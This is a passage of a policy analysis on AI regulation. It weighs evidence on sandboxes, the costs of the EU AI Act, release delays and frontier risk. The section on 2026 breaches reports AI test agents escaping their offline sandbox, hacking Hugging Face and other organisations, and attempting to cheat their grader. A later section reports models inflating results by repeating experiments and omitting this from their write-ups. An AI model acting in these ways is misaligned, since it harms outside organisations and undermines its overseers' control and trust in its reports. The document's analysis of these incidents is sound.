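The best evidence for any enabling measure comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016 and admitted firms in successive groups. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms in the sandbox with similar firms outside it, before and after each group joined. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards than those that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A firm with a 20% chance of finding an investor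 would have had about a 30% chance after entering.

The design is much better than a comparison of countries, since all the firms operated in the same economy under the same law. But the regulator chose which applicants to admit, and it may have picked firms that were about to succeed anyway. Investors may also have treated admission as a mark of quality. If they mainly valued that mark, a sandbox that admitted everyone would help much less.

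Raising money is also different from getting customers to use a product. A British payments firm needs the regulator's authorisation before it can trade, so early contact with officials removes an obstacle. Most firms that use AI to draft letters or forecast sales need no authorisation. The study therefore reasonably supports sandboxes in medicine and finance, where firms need approval, but gives little reason to expect a sandbox to raise adoption across an economy.

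### The cost of duties on AI uses

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the AI Act's requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checking conformity. An organisation using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures assume that companies already do much of what the Act requires. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

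The higher figures matter most to small suppliers. If the firm behind the triage tool spent €330,000 on a quality system and sold the tool to 50 hospitals, the cost would be €6,600 per hospital. If it sold the tool to only three, the cost would be €110,000 each, and the firm might give up. A large medical device company would probably already have a quality system.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS objected that Mueller had applied the cost of the high-risk duties to all AI spending, when the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If the true share were 10%, the same method would give about €3 billion. The objection is sound, although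 companies whose systems are not high-risk may still pay lawyers to confirm it.

The Commission also expected the Digital Omnibus package, which it proposed in November 2025, to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers changes to data and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act, and it depends on the assumption that companies would otherwise have done all the paperwork. Delaying a duty also saves less than removing it. The triage firm would save about €95,000 in maintenance by putting off its quality system for 16 months, but it would still have to pay to set the system up.

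These are all estimates, since the high-risk duties have yet to begin. They also leave out the value of AI that companies decide not to use, which could be the largest cost. Bick and colleagues found that European industries with 10 percentage points more AI adoption had 2 to 5 points more productivity growth over the periods they studied, though they stress that this doesn't show cause and effect. If even a small part of the relationship were causal, a rule that cut adoption by a single point could cost the EU more in lost productivity than in paperwork.

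Privacy law provides evidence that a duty on every firm that handles personal data can make ordinary businesses use less technology. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud computing company before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Two years later, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. Some of the reduction was intended, since companies deleted data they had no good reason to keep.

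### The cost of frontier duties and delayed releases

Frontier duties fall on a few very large companies, which can spread the cost over millions of customers. If a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spent $100 million on tests, audits and security to comply with frontier laws, and passed all of it on, its prices would rise by 0.5%. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on the developer's models would pay an extra $250, far less than the Commission's estimate for overseeing one high-risk system.

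There is no sign yet that Europeans pay a premium because of the AI Act. Bick and colleagues note that a standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus value added tax in Europe. Developers could be spreading the cost of European rules over customers everywhere, but that would make each customer's share even smaller.

A delayed release could do more harm than a small price rise, and Europeans have waited for several AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only that July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European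 regulators at the time was over training on users' personal data.

Privacy and competition law were the main causes of these delays, all of which came before the EU's frontier duties took effect. On 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. This one launch does not prove that the duties never cause delay, and the Commission could not enforce them in their first year. But it is hard to find a European delay that a developer has clearly blamed on a frontier safety duty.

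OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, and many people turned to tools that got around the block. This suggests that losing a model people already rely on is disruptive at first, but that the damage fades if they can find a substitute. Waiting a month for a slightly better model should do less harm, because users keep the old one in the meantime.

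Sudden withdrawals are therefore a greater danger to adoption than testing before release. The clearest case so far, in June 2026, came from export controls, not a frontier safety law.

### What companies say holds them back

Eurostat asks firms that have considered using AI but don't use it why they decided against it. A firm can give several reasons. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the 2025 answers as shares of all medium-sized and large firms, including those that already use AI.

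| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| AI would not be useful | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Lack of skills is the most cited obstacle, but the two legal concerns rank above data and cost. Legal uncertainty seems even more serious among firms with at least 10 employees that had considered AI but did not use it. AI Council at BCCI reports that 70% of these firms cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection.

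These firms make up only 11.1% of all those Eurostat covers, however. Another 20% already used AI, so nearly seven in ten EU firms neither used it nor had considered doing so. About 6% of all firms had considered AI and cited unclear legal consequences (54% of 11.1%). If perfect legal clarity had led all of them to adopt AI, EU adoption would have been 26% instead of 20%. The true effect would probably be smaller, because many of these firms also lacked skills or data. But the calculation leaves out firms that never considered AI because they assumed the law was against it, and users who would do more with it if they felt safer.

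Surveys rank the obstacles to AI adoption differently. In a Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, which also covered software for managing staff, small and mid-sized firms cited high investment costs (50%), legal uncertainty (49%) and a lack of expertise (48%) almost equally often, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). In South Korea, innovative small firms named a lack of skilled staff and cost as their main obstacles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *6 Out of 10 Innobiz Companies "Utilize AI"* (2025). But only 540 of the 23,206 companies invited replied, and keen users of AI may have been the most likely to reply.

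Frontier rules do not explain complaints about "unclear legal consequences." A bakery with 60 employees has no duties under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, so it is more likely to wonder who pays if a chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergens, or whether it may upload its payroll data. Repealing the frontier duties would answer neither question. Clear guidance on privacy and liability would help, and so might a new law if it settled who is responsible.

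### Whether buyers trust regulated AI more

Supporters of regulation often argue that it increases adoption because people avoid products they don't trust. Distrust is common. In the Eurobarometer survey, 49% of companies said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and about four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were assurances such as human oversight and monitoring of its reliability.

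People's answers to such questions are a poor guide to what they buy. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots before any frontier law existed. The argument is more plausible for a hospital choosing a triage tool, because the hospital cannot easily test the tool and a mistake could kill a patient. A trusted approval could save the hospital months of checking. Frontier rules are less likely to reassure such a buyer, since testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not show whether a triage tool ranks patients correctly.

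### Studies that could settle the question

There is limited evidence that enabling laws raise AI adoption. A sandbox can help participating firms raise money, but nobody has shown that a national promotional law raises adoption. There is very little evidence so far that frontier rules slow adoption. Broad duties on ordinary businesses can reduce their use of technology, as the GDPR did, but no study has found such an effect from duties on frontier developers. This is a reason to expect a small effect, but the duties are too new for it to prove there is none.

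*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines whether American candidates used less AI-generated content after their state's law took effect, comparing them with candidates in the same state before the law and candidates in other states in the same year. Researchers could use the same method to test other use-based rules, such as Illinois's law on AI in hiring, which took effect in January 2026. If Illinois employers began to use less AI in hiring than employers in other states, but just as much in accounting, the law would be the likely cause. The Census Bureau already surveys employers in every state, and a supplement last winter asked about 15 business functions, but the bureau would need to repeat those questions regularly.

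Sandboxes would be easier to study. If 600 qualified firms applied for 300 places, the government could admit 300 by lottery and compare their sales two years later with those of the other 300. Any large difference would come from the sandbox, because chance would have decided who got in. Britain could do this if its proposed AI Growth Lab attracts more applicants than it can take.

The effects of frontier rules are harder to test, because a developer usually sells the same model in every American state, which leaves no unaffected state for comparison. Researchers could instead record how long Europeans wait for each model after its American release. Suppose the average wait for models above the EU's compute threshold rose from 10 days to 40 after August 2025, while the wait for smaller models stayed at 10. The frontier duties would probably have caused the extra 30 days. This method would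 miss the delay if a developer postponed its launch everywhere, so researchers would also need the company's internal test schedule, which the AI Office could request.

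## Whether frontier risks justify binding law now

Frontier rules seem to cost ordinary businesses little, but they are worth having only if they reduce a real danger. In 2026 the evidence of danger came mainly from AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and from signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Governments have to decide whether this evidence justifies binding duties or whether companies' own precautions are enough.

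### The breaches of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, and OpenAI had applied fewer safeguards than it does for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online anyway, cooperated across tests that should have been separate, and also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed the grader would require more.

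The agents took limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. They also broke into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious this was. A security alert on 19 July finally led to an investigation, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later. The company called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this training was still on hold in late August.

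The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

In August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Moving tests from companies to governments will not prevent such accidents unless governments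 have better security.

A sceptic could call these ordinary security failures that companies can fix. OpenAI's later tests support that view. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in customers' versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Some agents also refused to join in, and OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening.

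But OpenAI already had many of these safeguards and had not applied them to the tests. A law could have required it to, though not one that covered only how customers use AI, because the main model was never for sale. The breaches are therefore good evidence for legal duties on internal testing and incident reporting, but much weaker evidence that a model could permanently escape human control.

### How quickly models are improving

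METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the time for some of the longest. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued for another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

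These results apply best to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In its other main study in November, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

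METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
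| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But developers also use compute to test ideas before training a new model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

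Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, progress would double if AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive and compute stayed the same, or if AI made them only twice as productive and their company doubled its research compute. Tadepalli notes that if research compute is an important cause of progress, a government could slow progress by limiting it.

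In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, considers whether progress could be faster. Researchers need compute as well as time, so Cotra reasons that AI may have to make them about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. If each new model then sped up work on the next, simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

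That forecast depends on the acceleration causing further acceleration, which METR has not shown. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but understood that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

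### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a way of training AI that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

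Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training, though it seems to have copied earlier methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably learned about the human technique in training still did not fully match it.

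In a later study, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. METR measured a company in which people choose the ideas and AI does much of the work, while Epoch AI's first test left the models to do everything. AI can double a company's speed even if it could not run the laboratory alone. Epoch AI's results are good evidence that full automation had not arrived by October 2026, but they do not rule out the acceleration METR found. Epoch AI's tests also cover only one research problem, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

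The misleading write-ups make automated research less useful because people have to check it. They are also a safety problem, since a company that relies on AI to test its own models could get equally misleading safety results. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK's AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

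### Whether voluntary safety is enough

Companies have taken costly precautions without a law requiring them. OpenAI paused important training, and Anthropic told two organisations about breaches they had missed. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

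The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its competitors keep working. The pause may still improve Anthropic's security, but as a way to slow the industry, it is a weak substitute for a rule that applies to every frontier developer.

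Voluntary reporting has been uneven too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

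Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, set at about twice the fastest earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

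The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing the details could make the race more dangerous, but it does not justify withholding them from a regulator that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

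The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered current models low-risk but personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

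By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Two resignations do not measure the risk, and people who leave may be more worried than those who stay. Laws protecting whistleblowers are still useful because outsiders can judge such warnings only if employees can safely share the evidence behind them.

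Companies have voluntarily taken real safety precautions, but each still decides when to act, what to publish and when to stop. The September accord with the White House did not change this, because it has no penalties. There is therefore already a strong case for legally requiring companies to report incidents and show regulators confidential evidence. The case for a power to delay or block models depends more on how likely a catastrophe is.

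### Acting before proof

People who favour waiting can point out that the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU did not clearly cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Legislators who started work after July 2026 knew to include such attacks. In another year, legislators may also know which tests predict dangerous behaviour and which only create paperwork.

But Congress would learn little from waiting a year if companies kept their most important findings secret, so the argument for waiting is weak against reporting duties.

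Supporters of early action add that governments could not undo some harms, such as deaths from an engineered virus or the spread of a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Faster progress also makes waiting riskier. If Anthropic continued at twice its old speed, a law that took 18 months to come into force would arrive after three years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, American states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

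The option-value calculation assumed that a rule would prevent all the harm. Most rules would remove only part of the risk, and waiting a year could also help legislators avoid mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe during that year, *S* the damage it would do, and *r* the share of the risk that a rule would remove. Let *C* be the cost of the rule for a year, including the benefits people lose when products arrive late, and *M* the extra cost of mistakes that legislators would avoid by waiting. Acting now is better when

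*p* × *r* × *S* > *C* + *M*

The left side is the expected cost of delaying the rule, and the right side is what the country saves by delaying it. The table compares two kinds of rule using illustrative figures, not estimates.

| | Security, audits and incident reports | Long delays to every new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for a year (*C*) | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Mistakes avoided by waiting (*M*) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
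| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | 10% | 50% |
| Acting now is better for a $1 trillion catastrophe if *p* is above | 2% | 12% |
| Acting now is better for a $10 trillion catastrophe if *p* is above | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe within a year. The lighter rule would prevent $5 billion of expected damage and cost $2 billion, so it is worth passing now. The delays would prevent $25 billion and cost $60 billion, so the legislator should wait to require them. At a probability of 20%, both would be worth passing, and the delays would have the larger net benefit.

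The severity of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the worst outcome were another breach costing $100 million, neither rule would be worthwhile even if the breach were certain. The damage so far therefore does not justify expensive rules by itself. The case for them depends on the chance that more capable models will cause far greater harm.

Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from frontier AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued. But legislators only need to judge whether it is high enough to make a rule worthwhile. Rules that impose little burden are worthwhile at a much lower probability, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on them.

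The calculation is less useful for human extinction. If the loss has no limit, even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify any rule, including one that banned nearly all computing. Supporters of strict rules therefore need evidence that the probability is more than negligible. They also need to show that their rule would reduce it, since a national delay might let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

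### What should change each side's mind

Those who prefer to wait should be more willing to support powers to delay or block models if METR found a similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model that matched an unseen human discovery in Epoch AI's test would be stronger evidence, because it would show that AI can supply the ideas as well as the labour. Another serious breach at OpenAI, despite its new controls, would suggest that companies cannot reliably solve the problem alone.

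Supporters of strict rules should become less worried if further data moved METR's estimate towards 1.1, or if growth in research compute turned out to explain most of the speed-up. They should also worry less if a long run of independent inspections showed that safeguards are active during internal tests and stop agents early. If benchmark scores kept rising but models still failed at ordinary office work, that would support the view that the scores exaggerate what AI can do.

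A year without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability they give to 5% should fall only from 50% to about 49%, because such a year was likely in either case. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so reliable reports of them would settle the disagreement much sooner.
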